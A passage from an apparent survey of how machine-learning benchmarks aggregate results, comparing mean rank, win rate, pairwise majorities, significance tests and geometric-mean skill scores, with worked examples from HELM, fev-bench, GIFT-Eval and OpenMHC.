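The theorem does not apply to averages because they use the sizes of the errors. Adding a third model does not change the difference between two models' average errors or between their skill scores against a fixed baseline. Zhang and Hardt point out that averages can violate a different condition in practice, since a task with a large scale may act as a dictator. S5 does so in the running example.

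The requirement is debatable, because the other models aren't always irrelevant. If dozens of independently developed models fall between two others on a scenario, that is some evidence that the gap between the two is large by the standards of the field. Ranks contain no other information about the size of a difference. But the quality of this evidence depends on which models are compared. In the running example, the six added models make A's deficit on S5 look enormous but don't make its leads on S1 to S4 look any larger, because all six models happen to be bad at those scenarios.

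### How much leaderboards change

Zhang and Hardt measured the effect on 11 leaderboards that rank by win rate, including three from HELM. From each they took the top 20% of the models and ranked them using only their results against one another. They then used an algorithm to search the remaining 80% for the group of models whose addition would change that order most. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one of the top models moved by half the maximum possible distance or more. One leaderboard, for the aesthetic quality of image generators, has 26 models and so about five in the top group. There, 40% of the pairs in that group changed order.

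These are worst cases, because the algorithm was free to choose the most disruptive additions. Rofin and colleagues ran a milder test, in which they started with two random systems from a language benchmark, added the others one at a time in random order, and checked after each addition whether the ranking of the first two had changed. The table gives the average number of changes over 50 runs:

| Rule | GLUE (30 systems) | SuperGLUE (22 systems) |
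|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| First places | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 4.2 |

The Copeland rule scores a system by the number of systems it beats on a majority of tasks, minus the number that beat it. Adding systems doesn't change the existing pairwise results, but it can change the order because each new system adds a comparison to every score. The rule is much steadier than the Borda count because a new system can change each score by at most one point, regardless of the number of tasks.

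Zhang and Hardt also found that the more a benchmark's tasks disagree about the order of the models, the more sensitive its ranking is. They call this disagreement "diversity" and measure it on a scale from 0, when every task gives the same order, to 1, when the orders are effectively random. Part of this relationship is necessary, because if every task ranks one model above another, adding another model cannot reverse their order.

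Across the win-rate leaderboards, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.61 when Zhang and Hardt measured sensitivity by the share of reversed pairs, and 0.50 when they measured it by the largest move. For seven benchmarks that average scores, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.77, but there they measured sensitivity to a different change. They replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones, which shrinks every gap between models on that task by the same proportion, like converting S5 from millimetres to centimetres. We therefore can't tell from the two sets of results whether averages or win rates are more stable overall. The fitted trends also include artificial benchmarks with identical or random tasks, which probably strengthens the correlations.

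Testing models on different things makes some instability in the ranking unavoidable. Choosing tasks that all rank the models the same way would remove it, but there would then be little point in having more than one task. Zhang and Hardt suspect that the instability also gets worse as a leaderboard grows, since a larger pool of models offers more ways to change the order at the top.

### HELM's change to mean scores

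HELM originally used mean win rate because its scenarios use different metrics, according to Gordienko and colleagues' study of benchmark rigging. In 2025 its Capabilities leaderboard switched to the mean score because win rates depend on which models are compared and can change with small variations in a scenario's scores. Later leaderboards, including Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) and HELM Long Context, also report mean scores.

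The published scores of HELM Long Context make it possible to check what a ranking by mean rank would have looked like. It covers 11 models and five tasks. These are the top five by mean score:

| Model | Mean score | Mean rank among these five | Mean rank among all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
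| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick each beat the other on two tasks and tie on the fifth. Their mean ranks are equal when only the top five models are compared, but Maverick's is better when all 11 are included. The whole difference comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a smaller and weaker model that loses to Maverick on every task but beats Flash at summarising novels, by 0.155 to 0.151.

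The mean score avoids this, but differences in scale between tasks affect it again. GPT-4.1 mini is second by mean score and last of the five by mean rank. It beats Maverick only on the two question-answering tasks from the RULER test, where scores are far apart. On the summarisation task, the scores of all 11 models lie between 0.11 and 0.18, so that task has very little effect on how the models' averages compare.

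According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, its leaderboards stay online but have received no new evaluations since June 1, 2026. Their win rates can therefore no longer change, but they will always depend on which models were included when evaluations stopped.

### Weaker versions of one's own model

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues give an example from time series classification, using published accuracies on 108 datasets. InceptionTime, a deep neural network, has a better mean rank than DrCIF, which works with intervals of the series, when the comparison includes ResNet, another neural network. When they replace ResNet with STSF, another interval method, DrCIF moves ahead of InceptionTime and the difference between the two becomes significant.

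ResNet is a weaker network than InceptionTime, and STSF is a weaker interval method than DrCIF. Including the weaker model of either pair improves the stronger one's mean rank relative to its rivals, for the same reason that X helped Q. The two models in a pair tend to do well and badly on the same datasets, so the weaker one often ranks between the stronger one and a rival when the stronger one wins, but seldom when the rival wins.

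A researcher could exploit this. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues created weakened versions of DrCIF and a rival, TS-CHIEF, by mixing their accuracies with those of a much simpler method. TS-CHIEF ranked above DrCIF when the comparison included the weakened TS-CHIEF, but below DrCIF when it included the weakened DrCIF instead.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, describe how the same thing can happen innocently. Researchers often present a new algorithm along with several simpler versions of it, to show that each component helps. Suppose there are k simpler versions and one existing rival, and that the simpler versions beat the rival whenever the new algorithm does and lose whenever it loses. When the rival wins, the new algorithm is one place behind it. When the new algorithm wins, the rival is k + 1 places behind. If p is the share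 of datasets on which the new algorithm wins, the mean ranks are

new algorithm: 2 − p

rival: 1 + p(k + 1)

The new algorithm has the better mean rank whenever p, the share of datasets it wins, is greater than 1/(k + 2), where k is the number of its simpler versions in the comparison. With no simpler versions, it has to win more than half of the datasets, but with four it needs to win only more than one in six. Real variants won't follow this pattern exactly, but the example shows how strong the effect can get.

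In the running example, adding six copies of B, each up to 1% worse than the original, would move B from last place to first by mean rank. B's mean rank would stay at 2.4, while A's would increase to 2.6 and C's to 4.6. Adding copies slightly better than B would instead lower its top-1 rate, because they would split its wins.

### Significance tests that depend on other models

The Nemenyi test described earlier compares the gap between two mean ranks with a critical difference. Both quantities depend on the other models. Benavoli and colleagues show that this can produce a significant difference out of nothing, using five imaginary classifiers on 20 datasets. They use a version of the test with a slightly stricter threshold. The accuracies (higher is better) and the resulting ranks are:

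| Classifier | Datasets 1–10 | Datasets 11–20 | Ranks | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 50% | 80% | 5 and 3 | 4.0 |
| W | 80% | 50% | 1 and 4 | 2.5 |
| F | 55% | 45% | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
| G | 60% | 85% | 3 and 2 | 2.5 |
| H | 65% | 90% | 2 and 1 | 1.5 |

V and W each win ten datasets by 30 points, so a test on these two alone gives a p-value of 1, the weakest possible evidence of a difference. When F, G and H are included, the mean ranks of V and W differ by 1.5, which is significant because the critical difference is about 1.4. Their mean ranks differ because F, G and H all fall between V and W on the datasets that W wins, but never on those that V wins.

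The test can also miss a real difference. In another example, Benavoli and colleagues compare the two weakest of five algorithms on 20 datasets. The five algorithms' scores vary across datasets around averages of 0, 1.5, 5, 6 and 7, with a standard deviation of 1. The sign test, which only counts how many datasets each of the two wins, detects the difference 94% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the test on mean ranks.

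The three strong algorithms almost always beat both weak ones and so rarely rank between them, which leaves the gap between the weak ones' mean ranks about the same as if only those two were compared. But the critical difference contains the factor √(M(M + 1)/6), which is 1 for two models and √5 for five. On 20 datasets, this raises the critical difference from 0.44 to 0.98. With no algorithm ranked between them, the two weak ones can differ by at most 1 in mean rank, and 19 wins out of 20 give a gap of only 0.9. The better of the two therefore has to win all 20 datasets, whereas the sign test requires only 15 wins. The better algorithm has about an 86% chance of winning each dataset, so its chance of winning all 20 is about 4%.

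The same instability occurs with real classifiers. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with a refinement called hidden naive Bayes on 54 datasets. They repeated the test with every possible set of two, three or four additional classifiers from a pool of five. The difference between the two was significant with 19 of the 25 sets. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.0002 in every case.

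The sign test and the Wilcoxon test avoid the problem because they use only two rows of the error table. The Wilcoxon test is more powerful because it also accounts for which differences are large, but it assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically. It also compares the sizes of differences across scenarios, so its result depends on the units. For A and B in the running example, its p-value falls from 0.63 to 0.13 if the errors on S5 are in metres instead of millimetres. The sign test gives the same result with either unit.

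Correcting these tests for the number of comparisons makes their results depend on the model set again. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values of all pairs from smallest to largest. With eight models there are 28 pairs, so the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/28, the next below 0.05/27, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that fails, so whether a pair passes depends on how many other pairs have smaller p-values. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared four strong classifiers alongside each of the 3,876 possible groups of four from 19 others. The p-values within the original four never changed, but the significant differences among them formed four different patterns, and the most common pattern appeared in fewer than half of the cases.

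Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues would drop such corrections, partly because a researcher can hide a defeat by adding enough algorithms to make it non-significant. Benavoli and colleagues want to keep them, whichever test is used, to limit the risk of false alarms. A correction limits the chance of any false alarm in a whole study, so the corrected result naturally depends on what the study contains and shouldn't be cited in other studies as a fact about two models. Publishing the uncorrected p-values as well lets readers apply whatever correction suits their question.

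### A table of pairs

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues instead propose showing every pair of models in a grid, which they call a multiple comparison matrix. Each cell contains the average difference between the two models, the number of wins, ties and losses, and the p-value of a Wilcoxon test. On the 108 datasets, for example, MultiROCKET is on average 1.2 percentage points more accurate than ROCKET, with 63 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses and a p-value of 0.002. ROCKET and H-InceptionTime are nearly even, with 51 wins, 8 ties and 49 losses. These entries are the same in every study that uses the same results.

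For the running example, the three pairs are:

| Pair | Wins / ties / losses | Average difference in error | Wilcoxon p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 / 0 / 1 | +1.72 | 0.63 |
| A against C | 4 / 0 / 1 | +0.82 | 0.56 |
| B against C | 2 / 0 / 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 |

Including the six new models would add rows to the table but leave these three unchanged. The table also shows both A's wins and its higher average error.

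The grid grows quickly as models are added. Five models need 10 cells and 24 models need 276, so for papers that introduce one new model, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues suggest showing only its comparisons with the existing ones. By default, the grid orders models by average accuracy, which doesn't depend on the model set but has all the weaknesses of averages. In the running example, it would list B first and A last.

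### When majorities form a ranking

Models can also be ranked by comparing them in pairs and placing one above another if it wins on a majority of tasks. In the running example, A beats both B and C, and C beats B, so the order is A, C, B, and adding another model cannot change it. In the example with P, Q and R, the majorities form a cycle, so this rule gives no order.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) argues that cycles are less of a threat than Arrow's theorem suggests. The theorem assumes that a rule must work for every conceivable combination of rankings, but real results have structure. Suppose the models can be arranged in a line, for example from small to large, so that each ranking has one top model and, on either side of it, places models lower the further away they are. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities among an odd number of such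 rankings can't form a cycle.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues used HELM's results on the 57 subjects of MMLU to measure how often majorities give a consistent order. This happened in 93.65% of 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same size.

This is weaker support for majority voting across tasks than it seems. The voters here are metrics within one subject, such as accuracy and running time, and four of the six are close variants of accuracy. With three accuracy metrics the order was always consistent, as expected when they measure nearly the same thing. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the share of consistent orders fell to 80.84%. Most of the sets also had only three to five models, and a larger set has more chances to contain a cycle. A search over combinations of accuracy and efficiency metrics on the full leaderboard found cycles in 51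 of the 57 subjects. In another collection, OpenML, only 40 of the 80 datasets gave a consistent order.

The same study shows that adding a model can change the order of the others, a problem that majorities solve. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models by average rank over accuracy, speed and length of output. Adding a Llama 2 model, the least accurate of all 16, dropped it to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it worsened only Claude 3 Opus's rank on speed. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

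A user can often still narrow the choice of models when there is a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* recommends looking first for a model that beats every other one, which can exist even if the models below it form a cycle. If there is none, the user can take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choose within that group by whatever matters most. On OpenML, 21 of the 40 datasets without a consistent order had a model that beat all the others, and in 18 of the other 19 this group was smaller than the full list.

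There is less evidence when the tasks are the voters, but it is encouraging. Gordienko and colleagues compared 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard, and for each benchmark they found a model that beats every other one.

### Two kinds of robustness

The study of benchmark rigging seems to point the other way from most of this section, because mean win rate came out as the most robust summary. The median shares of tasks that a developer would have to train on were:

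| Summary | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Can other models change the order of two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 28% | 54% | No |
| Median score | 40% | 50% | No |
| Majority over every rival | 51% | 50% | No, but cycles are possible |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% | Yes |

There is no contradiction, because "robust" has two meanings here. A developer who trains on test data changes the errors in one row of the table, while adding or removing models changes which rows the table contains. Mean win rate is robust to the first kind of change but not the second, and the reverse is true of averages.

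There is less evidence about the top of a leaderboard, where cheating helps most. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would be enough for three of the 22 models (14%) to rank first by average score and for one (5%) to rank first by mean win rate. Each count presumably includes the model already in first place, which needs no training.

More importantly, Gordienko and colleagues hold the set of competing models fixed. On a leaderboard that accepts uploads from anyone, a developer can also raise a model's mean win rate by uploading a handful of slightly worse versions of it. This takes little effort and looks like ordinary research, whereas training on 92% of the tasks is laborious and fairly easy to detect. Mean win rate is therefore a good defence against contaminated training data only if somebody also controls which models are entered.

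### Keeping the comparison stable

One way to control this effect is to rank every model against a fixed set of reference models. A model's rank on a scenario is then one plus the number of reference models with a lower error. With B and C as the references, A's mean rank is 1.4 whether or not the six newcomers are included, and each newcomer has a mean rank of 3.0.

A fixed reference set keeps the order stable, but the order still depends on which models are in the set. If the six newcomers had been among the references from the start, A would have been behind C. The organisers should therefore choose the references before they see the results, include different types of model, and publish the list with a version number. Once several new models beat every reference on every scenario, they all have a mean rank of 1.0 and the method can't separate them. The organisers then need a new set,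 and mean ranks from the old set can't be compared with those from the new one.

For a paper that compares only a few models, a table of pairwise results is simpler and more informative, and it can go beside the mean ranks. If one model has a better mean rank than another but loses to it on most scenarios, as Pangu-Weather does against FlexCast, the reader can see that their order depends on the other models compared. Another quick check is to recalculate the mean ranks with each model left out in turn.

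Variants of one's own model are best kept out of the main ranking and reported in a separate table, where they can show which components matter without affecting other models' ranks. Similarly, a leaderboard can rank only the best entry from each developer. This reduces the advantage of uploading many versions, although a developer could still open several accounts. Gordienko and colleagues used this approach as a check on BIG-Bench Hard, where the 4,507 models came from 718 accounts.

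## What ranks leave out, and summaries that keep the size of differences

A mean rank gives a narrow win and a crushing one the same credit. *MARS* shows what this can hide with a constructed comparison of three methods, here called J, K and L, on 40 datasets. The scores are accuracies, so higher is better:

| Method | 30 datasets | 10 datasets | Mean accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
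| K | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.75 |
| L | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 3.00 |

J's accuracy is 0.01 higher than K's on 30 datasets and 0.85 lower on the other ten. Its wins add up to 0.3 and its losses to 8.5, but its mean rank is better by half a place. If J's accuracy on those ten datasets were 0.94 instead of 0.10, neither method's mean rank would change. Mean rank is therefore the same whether J fails on a quarter of the datasets or is nearly level with K on all of them.

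The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the size of differences but keeps only a little of this information. Among the 40 differences between J and K, J's small wins share ranks 1 to 30 and its large losses share ranks 31 to 40. The rank sums are 465 for the wins and 355 for the losses, still in J's favour. A loss 85 times as large as a win counts, on average, for only a little over twice as much.

### When a rare failure should decide

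Mean accuracy is the better guide for someone who will use a single method on every dataset, can't predict where it will fail, and loses the same amount with each wrong answer. Suppose a method gains g on ordinary datasets and loses d on the ones where it fails. It has the higher mean only if the share of failures is below

g / (g + d)

For J this is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.85), or about 1.2%, so a single failure in 40 datasets would put K ahead. If the harm grows faster than the error, failures have to be rarer still for J to stay ahead. *MARS* gives the example of a diagnostic system that is slightly better on common diseases but misses a rare, life-threatening one. Similarly, in autonomous driving, a collision matters far more than a small navigation error.

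The mean rank is a reasonable choice if the failures are a poor guide to how J will perform in future use. J may have failed on the ten datasets because it couldn't read their file format, which a user could fix in an afternoon. Scores on different datasets may also not be comparable, in which case nobody can say how many one-point wins would offset an 85-point loss.

A user who can always predict when J will fail could use J on the 30 datasets and K on the ten, but this would raise mean accuracy by less than one percentage point, from 0.8375 for K alone to 0.845. For most purposes K is the better method, and the mean rank is misleading.

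### Scoring by the worst scenario

Someone who mainly wants to avoid a large failure can rank models by their worst result. On the 40 datasets, the worst accuracy is 0.80 for K, 0.10 for J and 0.08 for L, so K ranks first by a wide margin.

This summary addresses only that one concern. A method with an accuracy of 0.81 on all 40 datasets would rank above K, although K has the higher mean. A single wrongly recorded result can also determine the summary's value. A low percentile is less sensitive to such errors, and the surgical-instrument competition described earlier used one to measure robustness.

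Scoring models by their worst scenario also requires errors that are comparable across scenarios. In the running example, every model has its highest error on S5, so that scenario alone determines the order, which is B, C, A. One remedy is to divide each error by the lowest error on the same scenario and score each model by its highest ratio. The scores are then 1.2 for A, 1.3 for B and 1.5 for C, so A moves from last to first. The drawback is that a model's score can change when a new model achieves a lower error.

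*OpenMHC* applies the same idea to groups of people instead of scenarios. Besides each model's overall score, it reports the lowest of the scores for women, men, people under 40 and people aged 40 or over. In the task of filling gaps in the sensor data, women have the lowest score for 14 of the 15 methods that are compared with the baseline. About 77% of the participants are men. For the best methods, the worst-group score is only slightly below the overall score. LSM-2, a neural network, scores 61.4% overall and 59.4% for its worst group.

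### Weighting ranks by the size of the gap

*MARS* proposes a compromise between ranks and scores. It multiplies each rank by a weight that depends on how close the method came to the worst score on that dataset:

weight = (best score − worst score) / (method's score − worst score)

The best method has a weight of 1, and the weight grows as a method's score approaches the worst score. The formula would divide by zero for the worst method, so *MARS* gives it the largest weight among the other methods plus the largest step between neighbouring weights. A method's final score is its rank times its weight, averaged over all datasets, and lower is better.

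On each of the 30 datasets, J has rank 1 and weight 1, so it scores 1. K has rank 2 and a weight of 0.61/0.60, so it scores about 2.03. On each of the other ten, K scores 1. J has rank 2 and a weight of 0.87/0.02, or 43.5, so it scores 87. The averages are

J: (30 × 1 + 10 × 87) / 40 = 22.5

K: (30 × 2.03 + 10 × 1) / 40 ≈ 1.8

K now wins by a wide margin, as *MARS* intends. But the ten failures supply 870 of J's 900 points, or 97%, so a few scenarios dominate the result, much as S5 dominates the average error. *MARS* describes its scores as robust to a very small number of anomalous results, but in this example they aren't. J would still have lost to K, by 3.15 to 2.01, if it had failed on only one of the 40 datasets.

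The size of the penalty also has little to do with how badly J failed. J's weight is large because L did almost as badly, which leaves only 0.02 in the denominator. The next table changes L's accuracy on the ten datasets and leaves the results of J and K alone:

| L's accuracy on the ten datasets | J's score | K's score | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (as in *MARS*) | 22.5 | 1.8 | K |
| 0.00 | 5.5 | 1.8 | K |
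| 0.75 | 2.0 | 1.8 | K |
| L left out of the comparison | 1.75 | 3.25 | J |

Removing L, by far the weakest of the three, reverses the order of the other two. With only two methods, the loser always has a weight of 2 and a score of 4, however large the gap. The scores then depend only on the number of wins and lose the information about size that *MARS* set out to keep. Mean ranks also depend on the model set, but here they would put J ahead of K with or without L.

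The weights do have one advantage over a pooled average. They are ratios of differences within a dataset, so converting S5 from millimetres to centimetres would not affect them. For the errors in the running example, the method gives 2.6 for A, 4.0 for C and 4.5 for B, the same order as the mean rank.

### Relative errors and their geometric mean

A simpler way to remove the unit is to divide each error by that of a reference model on the same scenario. The result is a relative error, and a value of 0.8 means that the model's error is 20% lower than the reference's. The usual way to average relative errors r₁ to r_N over N scenarios is the geometric mean,

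(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N)^(1/N)

With B as the reference, the running example becomes:

| Model | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.875 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 0.978 |

On average, A's error is 12.5% below B's, and C's is 2.2% below B's. The order is A, C, B, the same as by mean rank and the reverse of the order by average error. S5 no longer dominates, because a 20% deficit there counts about as much as a 20% lead on any other scenario.

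The size of a difference still matters, however. A has the lowest average error only if its error on S5 is below 51.4, and the lowest geometric mean only if that error is below about 105. If that error were 600, A's geometric mean would be 39% above B's, but its mean rank would still be 1.4.

The skill score is one minus the geometric mean, so higher is better. With B as the baseline, A scores 12.5%, C scores 2.2% and B scores 0. A perfect model would score 100%, and a model worse than the baseline has a negative score, with no lower limit.

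### Why the reference doesn't change the order

The geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the ratio of two geometric means:

geometric mean of (model's error / reference's error) = geometric mean of model's errors / geometric mean of reference's errors

The denominator is the same for every model, so choosing another reference rescales all the results by the same factor and can't change their order. In the running example, the geometric means of the errors themselves are 2.99 for A, 3.35 for C and 3.42 for B. Dividing all three by C's gives 0.89, 1 and 1.02, and dividing them by A's gives 1, 1.12 and 1.14. Shchur and colleagues cite Fleming and Wallace's 1986 paper on summarising benchmark results, *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, for this property.

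Skill scores change with the baseline. A's error is 12.5% below B's, but B's error is 14.3% above A's, so a skill score is hard to interpret unless the benchmark states its baseline.

With an arithmetic mean of relative errors, the choice of reference model can determine which model looks better. Suppose model A has half the error of model B on one scenario and twice the error on another. Relative to B, A's errors are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so A appears to be 25% worse. If A is the reference instead, B appears to be 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases because the halving and doubling cancel, and *OpenMHC* gives this kind of cancellation as a reason for using it.

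The arithmetic mean is flawed because it weights each model's errors by one over the reference's error, so scenarios on which the reference happens to do well count most. A developer who could choose the reference could therefore influence the ranking.

### What the geometric mean gets wrong

Errors near zero cause the most obvious problem. A model with an error of exactly zero on one scenario has a geometric mean of zero and a skill score of 100%, however badly it does elsewhere. If the reference has an error of zero, the ratio is undefined. On the mushroom data in Demšar's table, where every score is perfect, every ratio would be zero divided by zero.

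*fev-bench* and *OpenMHC* therefore clip relative errors, replacing any value below 0.01 with 0.01 and any value above 100 with 100. Clipping gives less protection when there are fewer scenarios. Compared with a value of 1, a single value at the lower limit reduces the geometric mean by 4.5% across 100 scenarios and by 60% across five. Clipping can also make the order of the models depend on the baseline, since a ratio may hit the limit with one baseline and not with another. Shchur and colleagues therefore claim that the order is independent of the baseline only if no ratio falls outside the limits.

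When scores have a maximum, as accuracy does, the geometric mean of ratios can also favor different models depending on whether it is computed from accuracies or errors. Suppose one classifier is right on 99% of cases in one scenario and 50% in another, and a second classifier is right on 98% and 60%. The first has half the second's error in the first scenario and 1.25 times its error in the other, so its geometric mean error is 21% lower. But its geometric mean accuracy is 8% lower, because going from 98% to 99% halves the error and barely changes the accuracy.

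The geometric mean also gives equal weight to equal percentage changes in error. Halving C's error on S1, from 1.5 to 0.75, would improve its geometric mean as much as halving its error on S5, from 55 to 27.5. For the grid operator who pays €100 per megawatt-hour, the first improvement is worth €75 and the second €2,750. That operator should choose B, even though the geometric mean favours A.

Demšar objected to averages that let one excellent result make up for poor ones. That objection also still applies, because a model with half the reference's error on one scenario and twice its error on another can score the same as the reference overall.

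### Win rate and skill score in *fev-bench*

Shchur and colleagues report both a mean win rate and a skill score for every model in *fev-bench*. They give two reasons for not relying on the win rate alone: it ignores the size of differences, and it changes when new models join the benchmark. The skill score has neither weakness. Its baseline is always Seasonal Naive, a forecast that repeats the last season's values, and the formula is

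skill score = 1 − exp[(1/N) × sum over tasks of ln(clipped relative error)]

This is one minus the geometric mean, written with logarithms. Shchur and colleagues prefer the geometric mean to an arithmetic mean partly because it is less sensitive to outliers.

The two measures agree on the winner, Chronos-2, but not on several models below it. These are some of the results for 21 models on 100 tasks, using an error measure that covers the whole range of likely outcomes and not just one best guess:

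| Model | Mean win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |
| AutoETS | 33.0% | −26.8% |
| LightGBM | 31.8% | 21.0% |
| Seasonal Naive | 19.6% | 0.0% |

Skill score reverses the order of FlowState, Toto-1.0 and TabPFN-TS. TabPFN-TS beats its rivals less often than FlowState does, so its higher skill score must come from larger wins or smaller losses.

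A likely reason is that TabPFN-TS can use information about the future that a forecaster already has, such as planned promotions, whereas FlowState and Toto-1.0 ignore it. On the 42 tasks with extra data that vary over time, this information raises its skill score from 34.1% to 42.5%. Large gains on a minority of tasks raise a skill score more than they raise a win rate, which can rise by at most one percentage point per task.

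Win rate and skill score still rank FlowState and TabPFN-TS in opposite orders when Shchur and colleagues give equal weight to each subject area or to each data frequency, and when they drop the ten tasks that some model may have seen in training, so the benchmark's choice of tasks doesn't explain the difference. The two measures also rank FlowState and Toto-1.0 in opposite orders, but FlowState leads on both when each frequency has equal weight. On *fev-bench-mini*, a subset of 20 tasks, FlowState and TabPFN-TS have the same win rate, 70.2%, but their skill scores are 41.8% and 47.6%.

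AutoETS, an automatic statistical method, is a more extreme case. Its win rate is much better than that of Seasonal Naive and slightly better than that of LightGBM, but its average error is 27% above that of Seasonal Naive. Very large errors on a few tasks could produce this pattern. If AutoETS and LightGBM had equal errors on 90 tasks, relative errors of about 100 for AutoETS on the other ten would explain the whole gap in skill, but those ten tasks could lower its win rate by at most ten percentage points.

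The problem seems to lie in AutoETS's uncertainty estimates. When Shchur and colleagues score only the single best guess for each value, its win rate barely changes, at 33.1%, but its skill score rises from −26.8% to 2.3%. The low score therefore matters little to a user who needs only a best guess, but one who plans for bad outcomes should avoid the method.

### Mean rank and normalised error in GIFT-Eval

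GIFT-Eval, the forecasting benchmark on which TW3Cast came third, also uses two kinds of summary. In *GIFT-EVAL*, Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) divide each model's error by that of Seasonal Naive and average the results over 97 configurations, each a combination of dataset, data frequency and forecast length. They also rank the models on each configuration and average the ranks, so that no single dataset can skew the comparison. The ranks are based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a forecast's whole probability distribution with what happened.

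PatchTST, a neural network trained separately on each dataset, comes first by both summaries. Two pairs of models further down change places:

| Model | Mean rank | Average CRPS relative to Seasonal Naive |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 5.72 | 0.563 |
| iTransformer | 6.37 | 0.626 |
| TFT | 6.76 | 0.596 |
| DeepAR | 11.77 | 0.969 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 13.15 | 0.811 |

Both reversals come from the energy data, which make up about a third of the configurations. On these data, iTransformer has a slightly better mean rank than TFT (7.06 against 7.28) but a much higher average error (0.826 against 0.670), so it must do very badly on some energy configurations. iTransformer has the lower average error across all the other configurations.

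DeepAR has an average error of 1.37 on energy data, compared with 0.863 for Auto-ARIMA. It does much better than Auto-ARIMA on transport data, where its error is 0.554 compared with 0.790 and its mean rank is 6.47 compared with 15.87. The transport results substantially improve DeepAR's overall mean rank, but its large errors on energy data have more weight in the average error.

GIFT-Eval seems to average these relative errors arithmetically, which gives the failures more weight than a geometric mean would. Shchur and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that use a geometric mean, but the figures in the 2024 paper fit an arithmetic one. DeepAR averages 1.18 on the 43 configurations with several variables and 0.802 on the 54 with one. Weighted by the number of configurations, the arithmetic mean of these is 0.970, close to the published 0.969, while the geometric mean is 0.952. With an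 arithmetic mean, the order of models by average error could depend on the choice of Seasonal Naive as the baseline.

Aksu and colleagues also count first places, and the result is different again. Crossformer has the lowest error on 16 configurations, more than any other model, and PatchTST on ten. Aksu and colleagues call PatchTST a strong generalist, which its mean rank and average error both support.

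### Average rank and skill score in *OpenMHC*

*OpenMHC* takes its skill score from *fev-bench*. One of its tests asks models to predict 32 facts about people's health and behaviour from data recorded by their phones and watches. The baseline is a simple linear model:

| Model | Average rank | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| LSM-2 | 2.43 | 16.5% |
| MultiRocket | 3.53 | 8.1% |
| XGBoost | 3.65 | 12.3% |
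| Linear baseline | 4.71 | 0.0% |
| GRU-D | 5.19 | 3.6% |

XGBoost has a better skill score than MultiRocket but a slightly worse average rank. The difference in rank is small compared with its margin of error. GRU-D, a neural network, also has a better skill score than the linear baseline but a worse average rank.

How *OpenMHC* weights the tasks is part of the explanation. It defines the skill score as a geometric mean across tasks, but the overall scores here match a plain average of the scores for five subject areas. XGBoost scores 47.1% for demographics, −1.8% for medical conditions, 16.8% for vital signs and blood tests, −6.7% for mental well-being and 6.2% for sleep and lifestyle, which average 12.3%.

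The two demographic tasks together count as much as the 12 medical ones, so each demographic task has six times the weight of a medical one. Demographics account for 3.9 points of XGBoost's 4.2-point lead over MultiRocket. If all 32 tasks had equal weight, XGBoost would have a skill score of about 7.6% and MultiRocket about 4.0%, so XGBoost would still lead by about 3.6 points.

GRU-D's lead over the baseline depends more on the weights. It is better than the linear model on demographics and on vital signs and blood tests, but worse on the other three subjects, which contain 22 of the 32 tasks. Weighting all tasks equally would reduce its skill score from 3.6% to about 1.4%.

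Averaging the five scores this way also loses the main advantage of the geometric mean. A plain average of skill scores is one minus an arithmetic mean of ratios, so the order of the models could depend on which baseline is used. This probably matters little here because the scores for the five subjects are close together. It could matter much more in *OpenMHC*'s test of filling gaps in the data, where one crude method has a skill score of −381% on sleep.

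### Choosing a summary for the LIBS 2022 contest

The organisers of the LIBS 2022 chemical analysis contest had to choose between ranks and errors before they knew the results. Teams had to work out how much chromium, nickel, manganese and molybdenum 15 steel samples contained. The data came from laser-induced breakdown spectroscopy, which vaporises a speck of material with a laser and records the light it gives off. Each team could train its method on 42 samples of known composition.

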